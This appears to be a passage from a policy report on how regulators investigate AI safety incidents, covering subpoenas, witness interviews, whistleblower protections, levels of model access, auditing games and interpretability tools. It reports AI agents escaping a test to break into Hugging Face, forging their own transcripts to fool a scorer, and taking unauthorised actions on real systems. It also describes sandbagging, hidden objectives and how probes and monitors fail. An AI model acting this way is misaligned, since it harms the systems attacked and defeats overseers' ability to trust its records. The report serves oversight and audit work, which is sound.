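A closer comparison is the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), sent to OpenAI on 20 August 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in. It made 16 requests and gave OpenAI 25 days to respond. The office asked for the names of everyone involved in the test, the safety measures around it, records of how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, and documents on similar incidents. These correspond to items 1, 7, 9 and 11. The office did not ask about reward design by name, although it did ask for all materials about the unreleased model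 involved. An investigator who did not ask specifically about rewards might never learn that they mattered.

### How requests go wrong

Agencies often ask for documents that don't exist. An official used to investigating banks may ask a company for "the risk assessment approved by the model committee." If the company has no such committee, and a team lead approved the test with a thumbs-up on a chat message, it can truthfully reply that it has no such document.

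The regulator can solve this problem by finding out what records the company keeps before finalising the request, and then asking for "whatever records show who approved the test". In its 2025 order the FTC told companies to contact its staff within 14 days, list the questions they couldn't fully answer, and name whoever held the missing information. They also had to explain every incomplete answer. The Alabama Attorney General required OpenAI to tell him if no document matched a request. If someone had destroyed a document, OpenAI had to say who, when, how and why.

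A company's honest answer that it has no such document can be useful to the regulator. If the company told customers that it assessed every dangerous test in advance, but it has no assessment of the test under investigation, that is evidence that the claim was false.

Companies can also read a word more narrowly than the agency intended, and the agency may never find out because the answer looks complete. A company might take "deployment" to mean only release to the public, and so leave out a model that hundreds of its employees use every day. Asked for its "safety evaluations", it might leave out a test of whether a model can break into computers because it files that test under "capabilities".

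Alabama's subpoena defines "document" at length but never defines "materials", the word it uses in six of the 16 requests, including the one about the unreleased model. OpenAI could dispute whether "materials" covers the model's weights.

A regulator should define its terms by function, not by name. For example, "evaluation" could mean any exercise in which someone ran the model to learn how it behaves. The FTC defined documents this way in 2025, so the term covered chat messages, work-tracking tickets, material on GitHub (a service where programmers store and discuss code) and information on employees' own devices used for work. The regulator should also require the company to state any interpretation it adopted, so that officials can object while there is still time.

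Some requests bring in more documents than the agency can read. The Alabama Attorney General asked for all documents "relating to" the intrusion or the test, and defined the phrase as "relevant in any way". If such a request produced two million documents and an official could read 50 an hour, reading them all would take 40,000 hours. A team of ten, each working 1,600 hours a year, would need two and a half years. Software can put the documents most likely to be relevant first, but a company can still lawfully hide a damaging message among so many others.

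In 2025 the FTC often asked for "documents sufficient to show" a fact, which reduces the number of documents a company has to produce. But the company chooses which ones to send, and it will probably send the final report rather than the arguments that led to it. The phrase works well for background facts, such as when a model went on sale. For a disputed decision, the regulator should ask for all documents and messages about it, but only from a few named people and covering a few weeks, and widen the search if these show that someone else was involved.

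A request for AI records should also demand the original files. Alabama's instructions call for most documents as images of letter-sized pages, with the text in separate files, though spreadsheets and databases may keep their original form. Page images suit emails, but a transcript of an agent's 9,000 actions would be far harder to sort by time or by tool in that format.

### Questioning technical staff

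Engineers know a good deal that nobody writes down. A researcher may dislike the shape of a graph during training and restart the run from the previous day's saved version. The only written record might be "restarted from checkpoint 41". The code will show what changed, but the reason may exist only in the researcher's memory and an informal conversation. Similarly, in 2025 some testers thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off, which a form asking only for test scores would not have captured.

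Memories fade and people in this industry change jobs often, so interviews should start early. A sensible order would be:

1. the people who run the logging and storage systems, who know what records exist and what the company deletes
2. the engineers who built and ran the test
3. the staff who reviewed its safety or raised objections, and any outside evaluators
4. the managers who approved it
5. the executives who set the deadlines and spoke to the public

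Collecting documents and questioning junior staff first lets investigators use records and first-hand accounts when they interview executives. An executive who says "nobody raised this with me" is easier to question if the investigator already has a message showing that someone did. But junior staff may tell the company's lawyers what the investigators asked, which gives executives time to prepare. If investigators suspect a cover-up, they may do better to question the executives first, before anyone knows what evidence they have. Otherwise, they can hold the interviews within a few days of each other and see each witness separately.

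Questions about specific events usually work better than questions about policy. An investigator could ask an engineer to open the dashboard from the night of the escape and explain what each line meant to them at the time. It is useful to ask what the engineer expected the agent to do, because the records may not show whether its behavior surprised them. It is also useful to ask which tests they wanted to run but didn't get to. The investigating team needs someone who understands the answers well enough to ask follow-up questions.

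Former employees are worth finding early. They may speak more freely, and they may remember documents that the company's answer left out.

### Compulsion, lawyers and confidentiality agreements

The FTC can compel an engineer to testify, and so can the Competition and Markets Authority if the engineer is in the UK. The EU's AI Office cannot do so in a case about a general-purpose model. It can send the company written questions, including questions about what a named engineer knew on a given date, but the company's lawyers will probably draft the reply, and the Office cannot immediately ask how the engineer knows something.

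The FTC can demand testimony from a named person or tell a company to choose someone to speak for it. The chosen person has to prepare and can give the company's official account of a long project, but may not have been present when the company made a particular decision. The agency needs to question the people who were there to find out what they knew.

A company lawyer who attends an engineer's interview normally represents the company, not the engineer. The two may have different interests, for instance if the company wants to blame the engineer for ignoring an alert. An engineer may also hesitate to criticise a manager while the company's lawyer is taking notes. Investigators should ask each witness whom the lawyer represents and tell the witness about any right to bring a different lawyer.

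The lawyers will often have interviewed the same people already. Legal privilege may protect their notes, but investigators can still ask witnesses what happened and which documents they read to prepare. If five engineers use the same unusual phrase about the incident, they may have read the same summary.

Confidentiality agreements cause the most trouble when testimony is voluntary. A private contract does not normally excuse a witness from a compulsory demand, but fear of a lawsuit could easily stop someone from volunteering. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. An agency that relies on voluntary interviews should ask the company to confirm in writing that current and former staff may speak to it. A legislature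 could go further and void any contract term that prevents them from doing so.

### The FTC's demands for testimony in October 2026

Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC's document demands of 14 October to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials as well as the incidents. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the agency planned to compel top executives to testify about their products.

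On 26 October, 12 days later, the FTC sent Anthropic executives demands for testimony. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them.

Twelve days is very little time to obtain and read the answers to a 50-page demand. If the executives testify soon, the FTC will question them without much of the evidence it would need to challenge their accounts. The agency may have planned the hearings for later, or may want the executives' accounts on record before they know what the documents contain.

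*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors on the day the testimony demands went out, said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Executives who believe an agency has singled them out will probably volunteer less, so it helps if a regulator can explain why it chose each witness.

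Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. An evaluator's staff can be valuable witnesses because they may have kept their own notes of what a developer showed them and what it refused to show. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer may show an evaluator less if it expects the evaluator to become a witness.

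### Whistleblowers

An employee who comes forward can alert a regulator to a failed evaluation or an ignored warning that it might not otherwise know to ask about.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of violations of the act. The directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants from retaliation. If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who break a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal a violation.

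Under the directive, a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the rules covered it. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to internal tests, but an engineer who reports an escape from a test should not lose protection if a court later decides that the act did not apply.

Many of the engineers who know most about these models work in California, where a European rule against dismissal may help them little in practice. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars developers from using contracts to stop these employees from making protected reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports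 through it.

These protections have several gaps. An engineer who designs rewards but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify under SB 53, even if they understand the cause of an incident better than anyone. The law's list of recipients excludes foreign regulators, so a safety researcher in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office in Brussels cannot count on protection. The report must also concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary break-in would fall far below the law's thresholds for catastrophic risk, but an employee who reported one might still be protected if the company had ignored its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs.

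California's general labour law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. It is less helpful to someone who reports a danger that no law yet prohibits.

Investigators can also expose a whistleblower by accident. If an agency asks for "the memo of 12 May about sandbox escapes" and only four people received it, the company has four suspects. A request for all memos about the test from April to June, with no mention of the tip, is safer.

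The Alabama Attorney General took a bigger risk by requiring OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The answer would help investigators decide whom to interview, but someone at OpenAI would have to compile a list of the company's internal critics. An agency could instead ask for the complaints with a number in place of each name. It could then request the names it needs and ask that they be sent by a small group of people who have no say over anyone's pay or promotion.

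## How much access to the model an investigator needs

Documents and witnesses can show what a company knew about its model, but to learn how the model behaves, investigators have to run it or look inside it. Their access could range from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights and all the training data. Developers resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, so investigators need to know what each extra level would let them learn.

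The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are too broad to specify how much access an investigator needs. "Black-box" covers both a free chat account and a private connection that accepts a million questions a day, which lets an investigator do far more.

### From a customer account to the training data

The public interface is the easiest place to start, and a regulator usually needs no special power to use it. An official can open an account and see what customers see, including the effects of the system prompt and the filters. The company doesn't have to know that the user is a regulator. This works well for checking whether a product does what its maker advertises. But the official can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, can't control the settings, and soon reaches the message limit.

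With private access to the API, the investigator can choose the version, system prompt and temperature, and ask many more questions. The number of questions matters most for rare faults. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000, an investigator needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Collecting that many takes 300 days at 100 answers a day, or 50 minutes at ten a second.

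Explaining individual decisions also takes many calls to the model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two common methods, SHAP and LIME, typically need 500 and 5,000 extra calls respectively to explain one decision, because they change details of the input and record how the output changes. Explaining 1,000 loan decisions would take 500,000 calls with SHAP or five million with LIME. The paper proposes a method that needs no extra calls. It uses existing decisions to find which details best predict the outcome, but it can't show that changing a detail would change the decision. If a lender's model rejects people with low incomes, and many of them live in one district, the method could mark the district as important even if it isn't one of the model's inputs.

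The next level of access is output probabilities. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, and the software picks from these. Suppose an investigator asks an agent whether to approve a suspicious payment, and it answers "no". The probabilities might be 97% for "no" and 3% for "yes". Without access to them, the investigator would have to ask about 1,100 times to measure that 3% to within one percentage point. Reading the probabilities works well for one-word answers, but an agent can do the same harmful thing in thousands of ways, and no single probability covers them all.

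Developers also train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. A version without safety refusals shows what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. It doesn't show how often people get round them, which depends on how good the safeguards are.

A version of a model without safeguards is risky to test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models ran without cyber safeguards so that testers could evaluate them. In three incidents, a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment let the models reach the internet, where they gained access to real computer systems. In another, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A regulator that demands this kind of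 access takes on the same risk.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a product may hide this text or show only a summary. The full text can reveal a plan that the answer leaves out. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its system for monitoring written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

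The agents also tampered with this evidence. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. According to Henry, METR found successful small-scale forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better forgeries it had missed.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of work at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

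An investigator who suspects that a model can do more than its test scores indicate can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. A developer can offer this through an API without handing over the weights. If the model's scores jump after training on one or two examples, it probably had the ability already. The jump doesn't prove that the model was hiding the ability, because a few examples can also raise scores by clarifying the task.

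An investigator with access to a model's internal activity can read its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. The investigator can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to accompany false answers. A probe can detect something that never appears in the model's output, but it may be hard to establish what the pattern means.

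With the full weights, investigators can do all of this on their own equipment, without the developer helping or watching. Nobody can switch the model between tests, and the developer's own expert can later repeat a test on the same file. With saved versions from different dates, investigators can find out when a fault appeared. They need powerful computers and skilled staff, and must protect the weights from theft.

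Even with access to a model's activations, investigators may need the training data to find the cause of a behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. A tool that translates activations into English suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

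The researchers got the idea from the model's internal activity and found support for it in the data. Without such a lead, an investigator with billions of training examples to search may not know what to look for.

### What European law lets investigators demand

Article 92(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued for years about whether that includes weights. Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, largely removes the doubt. It says that access may include:

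- an API, or access from inside the company
- source code
- weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction

Access may also include everything the developer's own employees have. This is useful because officials don't have to know what a company's internal tools are called. If the safety team has a version of the model without refusals, the AI Office can ask for it.

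Employee-level access would not be enough in some cases. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. Access under Article 2 "is not limited to" what employees have, so an investigator could get more, but a deleted model would still be unavailable.

The Commission can set minimum technical requirements, including how quickly the model responds and how many requests it handles. A developer that allowed one answer a minute would technically be giving access, but an investigator would need about three weeks to collect 30,000 answers. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

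The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that can read the questions in its logs can work out what officials suspect. It could then fix the fault before they finish, or prepare better answers for the questions it expects next. But the logs also help a developer notice if someone is stealing the model, and help it challenge an unfair test later. The AI Office should therefore keep its own complete record and, if it relies on the results, be ready to show the developer the relevant parts.

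Article 2 doesn't mention training data or fine-tuning, but its list is open-ended, so it probably doesn't rule them out. Officials with the weights could fine-tune the model themselves. An information request under Article 91 looks like the safer way to get training data.

These powers go well beyond what outside investigators have obtained by agreement. In the only external investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

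Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under even tighter terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator investigating Anthropic could hardly accept such terms.

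Paragraph 12 of *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to give national authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. The authorities can get this access remotely, for instance through an API.

Paragraph 13 makes access to source code a last resort. An authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Article 92(3) sets no such condition for the code of a general-purpose model, although the AI Office can generally start a compliance evaluation only if its information requests have not produced enough information.

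Article 74 puts access to data before access to source code, which makes sense for a trained model, but neither paragraph mentions weights. A provider could argue that weights are neither data sets nor documentation, and that if they count as source code, the authority must try everything else first. A drafter who copies Article 74 should mention weights explicitly and say which rule applies to them.

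### An experiment with three kinds of audit

Companies and auditors have argued about access for years with little measurement. Goyal and colleagues simultaneously varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask, and how much computing power the auditor could use. They measured computing power by the size of the detector the auditor trained.

Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 answers from each. More answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, and a larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the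 model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more of them to estimate it.

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats. For example, a regulator might ask how a lender's model treats a particular applicant, and the lender might send back the result for a similar applicant with the opposite outcome. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the auditor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

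An auditor who saw only the predictions scored about 0.50, however many questions it asked and however much computing it used. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 would be weak evidence that a company had committed fraud. A regulator with the right weights could avoid this problem by running the applicant's data through the model itself.

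In the third task, the auditor had to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if it was wrong, the model had been told to deceive, and the model otherwise answered the question correctly. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Transcripts for training the detector | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
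|---|---|---|
| 100 | — | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no access to the internals. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the detector's score on average. With only the text of the reply, the detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where its score kept improving as the auditor saw deeper layers.

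The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on such lies, including a model denying that it knew something after a user stated a harmful purpose, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47. More training data often lowered these scores further, and more access also lowered them for some kinds of lie, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. They may partly have learned to recognise an instruction to lie.

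An investigator rarely has thousands of labelled examples of the kind of lie in question, which is a serious problem when using a probe to detect it. The investigator should not tell a court that a probe is 99% reliable just because it scored 0.99 in the laboratory.

The experiment has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs, and the study's main charts show the best of 64 attempts. Investigators might also learn more from the same access by using other methods. Goyal and colleagues did not test full weights or training data, so their finding that deeper access brings diminishing returns applies only to activations.

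### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Researchers can then check the answer, which they usually can't do with a real model.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Goyal and colleagues attribute the successes to access to the weights and training data, and report that the team limited to an API failed. This may be the best-known evidence for deep access, but it rests on one model and one unsuccessful team.

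Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can attempt it many times because they don't remember the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, while a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving it. The researchers had used this puzzle to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often in other cases.

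Investigators may not need the training data, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their tool for translating activations into English, and the agents could find the root cause of the same model's behaviour without seeing the data.

AuditBench had different results. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

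| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals, but they needed controls that an ordinary chat window lacks and enough capacity to try many prompts. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read its internals helped the investigating agent find this favouritism. But when the agent made the model write messages as if it were the user, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent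 found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

Internal access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, it lowered the rate by three to four percentage points, partly because the agent followed false leads from noisy results. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of such tools as they improve.

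These results contradict those of Anthropic's first game less than they seem to, because the tasks were different. In AuditBench, investigators have to find out what a model does, which they can often discover by provoking the behaviour. In the earlier game, they had to find the objective behind the behaviour, and access to the model's internals and training data helped.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or performing worse on a test than they could. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. They had 160 hours of staff time to examine transcripts, try different prompts and read activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged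 all three that were not sandbagging.

To make detection harder, the opposing team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. It also gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the probes.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task restored every sandbagger's full performance. But the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training also improved some honest models.

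A regulator that wants to know whether a model can help to make a weapon may be able to find out by fine-tuning it, without proving that the model was hiding anything. But the same result proves little about whether the developer trained the model to fail safety tests unless the regulator also has the training records. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to restore than one that researchers have trained to do it.

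Auditors do better when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to openly sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones.

### Limits of reading a model's internal activity

Investigators will increasingly want to look inside models as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey writes that inquiries into recent incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For example, a developer might argue that its agent attacked a real hospital because the agent believed the hospital was simulated. To test that defence, a regulator would need some evidence of the model's state at the time.

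The most readable evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, the tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the Russian case. Each consists of two language models. One turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. Their score is

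$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score doesn't mean that the description is true, because the score compares lists of numbers and doesn't check any claims (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that replacing a claim with a false one often left the rebuilt activation unchanged. In one publicly released tool, the rebuilt activation depended on as few as about 2% of the specific claims.

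Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their tool invents details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. They find that it usually gets the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring words. This is good enough for a researcher looking for ideas, but a regulator may need the kind of detail the tool gets wrong, such as which company the agent thought it was attacking.

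Claims about what a model believes are harder still to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that their tool can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The tool reported this suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that an activation that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. An opposing expert would be quick to raise this objection in court.

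Each tool is also made for one specific model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy than the original, and that training a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit. The study therefore used existing tools, unchanged, on 12 fine-tuned models that would hint at a secret word but never say it. The tools' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, enough to give an investigator a lead.

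In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims these tools make and improved their results on auditing tasks. They also found that extended training can make a tool worse at some of these tasks, so an expert who relies on such a tool should have to show how it performed on the kind of question at issue.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Explaining models completely is no longer its main focus. The team's tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

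Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and agents, a combination that fairly describes the summer's break-ins.

For now, a regulator should use a reading of a model's internals as a lead, and confirm it by changing the inputs, searching the training data or finding a document. A fine based on the reading alone would be easy to challenge.

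### Matching access to the question

The experiments support matching the level of access to the investigator's question. The table lists suggested starting points and when to ask for more access.

| Question | Where to start | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product treat two groups differently? | Private API with high limits | The company may be falsifying answers, or the cause matters |
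| How often does the model do something harmful? | Private API with high limits, and output probabilities for short answers | The fault appears only in the company's internal version |
| Could the model do something dangerous? | A version without refusals | The model may be underperforming, so fine-tune it |
| Is the company returning genuine answers? | Weights that the regulator can run itself | The weights may be the wrong ones |
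| Why did an agent act as it did? | Logs, full written reasoning and replay | The reasoning is missing or unreliable, so examine internal activity |
| What in training caused the behaviour? | Training data, training records and saved versions | The records don't explain it, so examine internal activity for leads |

There is a good case for ignoring this rule and always demanding full access. Investigators often don't know the right question at the start. In AuditBench, agents sometimes had evidence of the planted behaviour and still failed to guess what it was. Asking for access in stages also takes time and gives a company several chances to object. Above all, a company that controls what the regulator sees can mislead it, and Goyal and colleagues' second task shows that the regulator may be unable to tell.

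But full access has drawbacks even when the company cooperates. Every extra copy of the weights is one more that someone could steal, and a small agency could spend months setting up a model to answer a question it could have answered with 10,000 API calls. More information can also mislead investigators, as when noisy tools distracted the agents in AuditBench.

A regulator should have the legal power to demand every level of access, and the arguments for full access are strongest on this point. An investigation can start with the access its question requires, because an early preservation order keeps the rest available. If the regulator has reason to suspect deception, or if the harm is severe and its cause unknown, it should ask for the weights and training records immediately.

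Article 2 of the implementing regulation comes close to this, since it allows very deep access but requires it to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission's decision must specify the means and components in advance, so moving from an API to the weights would probably need another decision unless the first one provided for it. The AI Office could save time by setting out the stages in its first decision, along with the findings that would trigger each one.

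## Inspecting offices and computers, and keeping weights secure

An access order leaves the company in control of what it hands over. A regulator that doesn't trust the company can send officials to its offices without warning, as competition authorities have done for decades. These inspections worked well when the evidence was in filing cabinets, but a developer's weights are usually in a cloud company's data centre, often on another continent. The developer's office in Dublin or Paris may house mainly lawyers, sales staff and a few engineers.

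### What inspectors can find at an office

Officials who make a surprise visit to such an office will rarely find the model, but they may find open work chats, notebooks and drafts that nobody would have thought to send in response to a written request. They can also question an engineer before the lawyers have prepared an answer. Staff have less time to delete anything, although a colleague in California could still do it within minutes of a phone call.

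For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Union's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* allows officials to enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU, and to examine and copy data and other material on any medium. They may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with police where appropriate.

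Some countries require a judge to authorise the visit. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a violation and how serious it is. The judge may not demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. The office can apply for authorisation as a precaution, and it usually should, because a company that can turn officials away until the next morning could delete files overnight.

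All these powers are weaker when the evidence is on a remote computer. The right of entry covers premises "of the operator concerned", and a rented data centre belongs to someone else. The AI Office could argue that the EU's general market surveillance rules, which Article 75a draws on, cover any premises that a company uses for its business. Even if the office won that argument, its officials would need the cloud company's staff to find the right servers among rows of near-identical ones holding many customers' data. If the data centre is outside the EU, in Virginia for example, they have no right to enter it.

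Article 75a also does not specify whether officials may use an engineer's laptop in Paris to copy weights stored in Virginia over a live connection. The Commission has suggested settling the same question in its competition rules by covering business records wherever a company stores them. Even if officials may use the connection, copying a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second office line takes almost four and a half hours, and an administrator abroad could cut off the laptop in seconds.

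A seal on a door doesn't stop anyone from logging in from elsewhere. The closest equivalent for a remote server is an order to retain data. The office can make this order under the same article and should deliver it as its officials walk in. The article also allows remote inspections, in which officials might watch over a video link while an employee searches a database. That may be the only practical way to inspect servers abroad, but it leaves the employee in control of the search.

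In a case about a general-purpose model itself, the AI Office can only order access and has no right to inspect the developer's premises. An access order is the better way to obtain weights, because the developer has to comply wherever its computers are, but an unannounced inspection would be better for obtaining notebooks and unguarded answers.

### The search of X's offices in Paris

French prosecutors have used a search in a case involving an AI model. In January 2025 they opened an investigation into the social network X after two complaints. They widened it after the chatbot Grok produced nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and posts denying the Holocaust. According to the Paris public prosecutor (Parquet de Paris, 2026), investigators searched X's French premises on 3 February 2026 with the gendarmerie's cyber unit and in the presence of Europol, the EU's police agency.

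DDG, a law firm, lists the evidence investigators wanted: data on content moderation, technical information on the algorithms that recommend and rank posts, material about Grok, and internal documents on how the company made decisions. The prosecutor's announcement names only the suspected offences. Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026) reports that Europol sent a specialist analyst and that the aim was to analyse Grok's algorithms. A search in Paris could probably support only part of that analysis, because Grok's developer is American and the French office of a social network is an unlikely place to keep a copy of the weights.

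X called the search "law enforcement theater". In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it complained that prosecutors were pressuring its American managers by targeting French employees "who are not the focus of this investigation". The complaint also describes the prosecutors' difficulty fairly well, because they could search only where X had an office.

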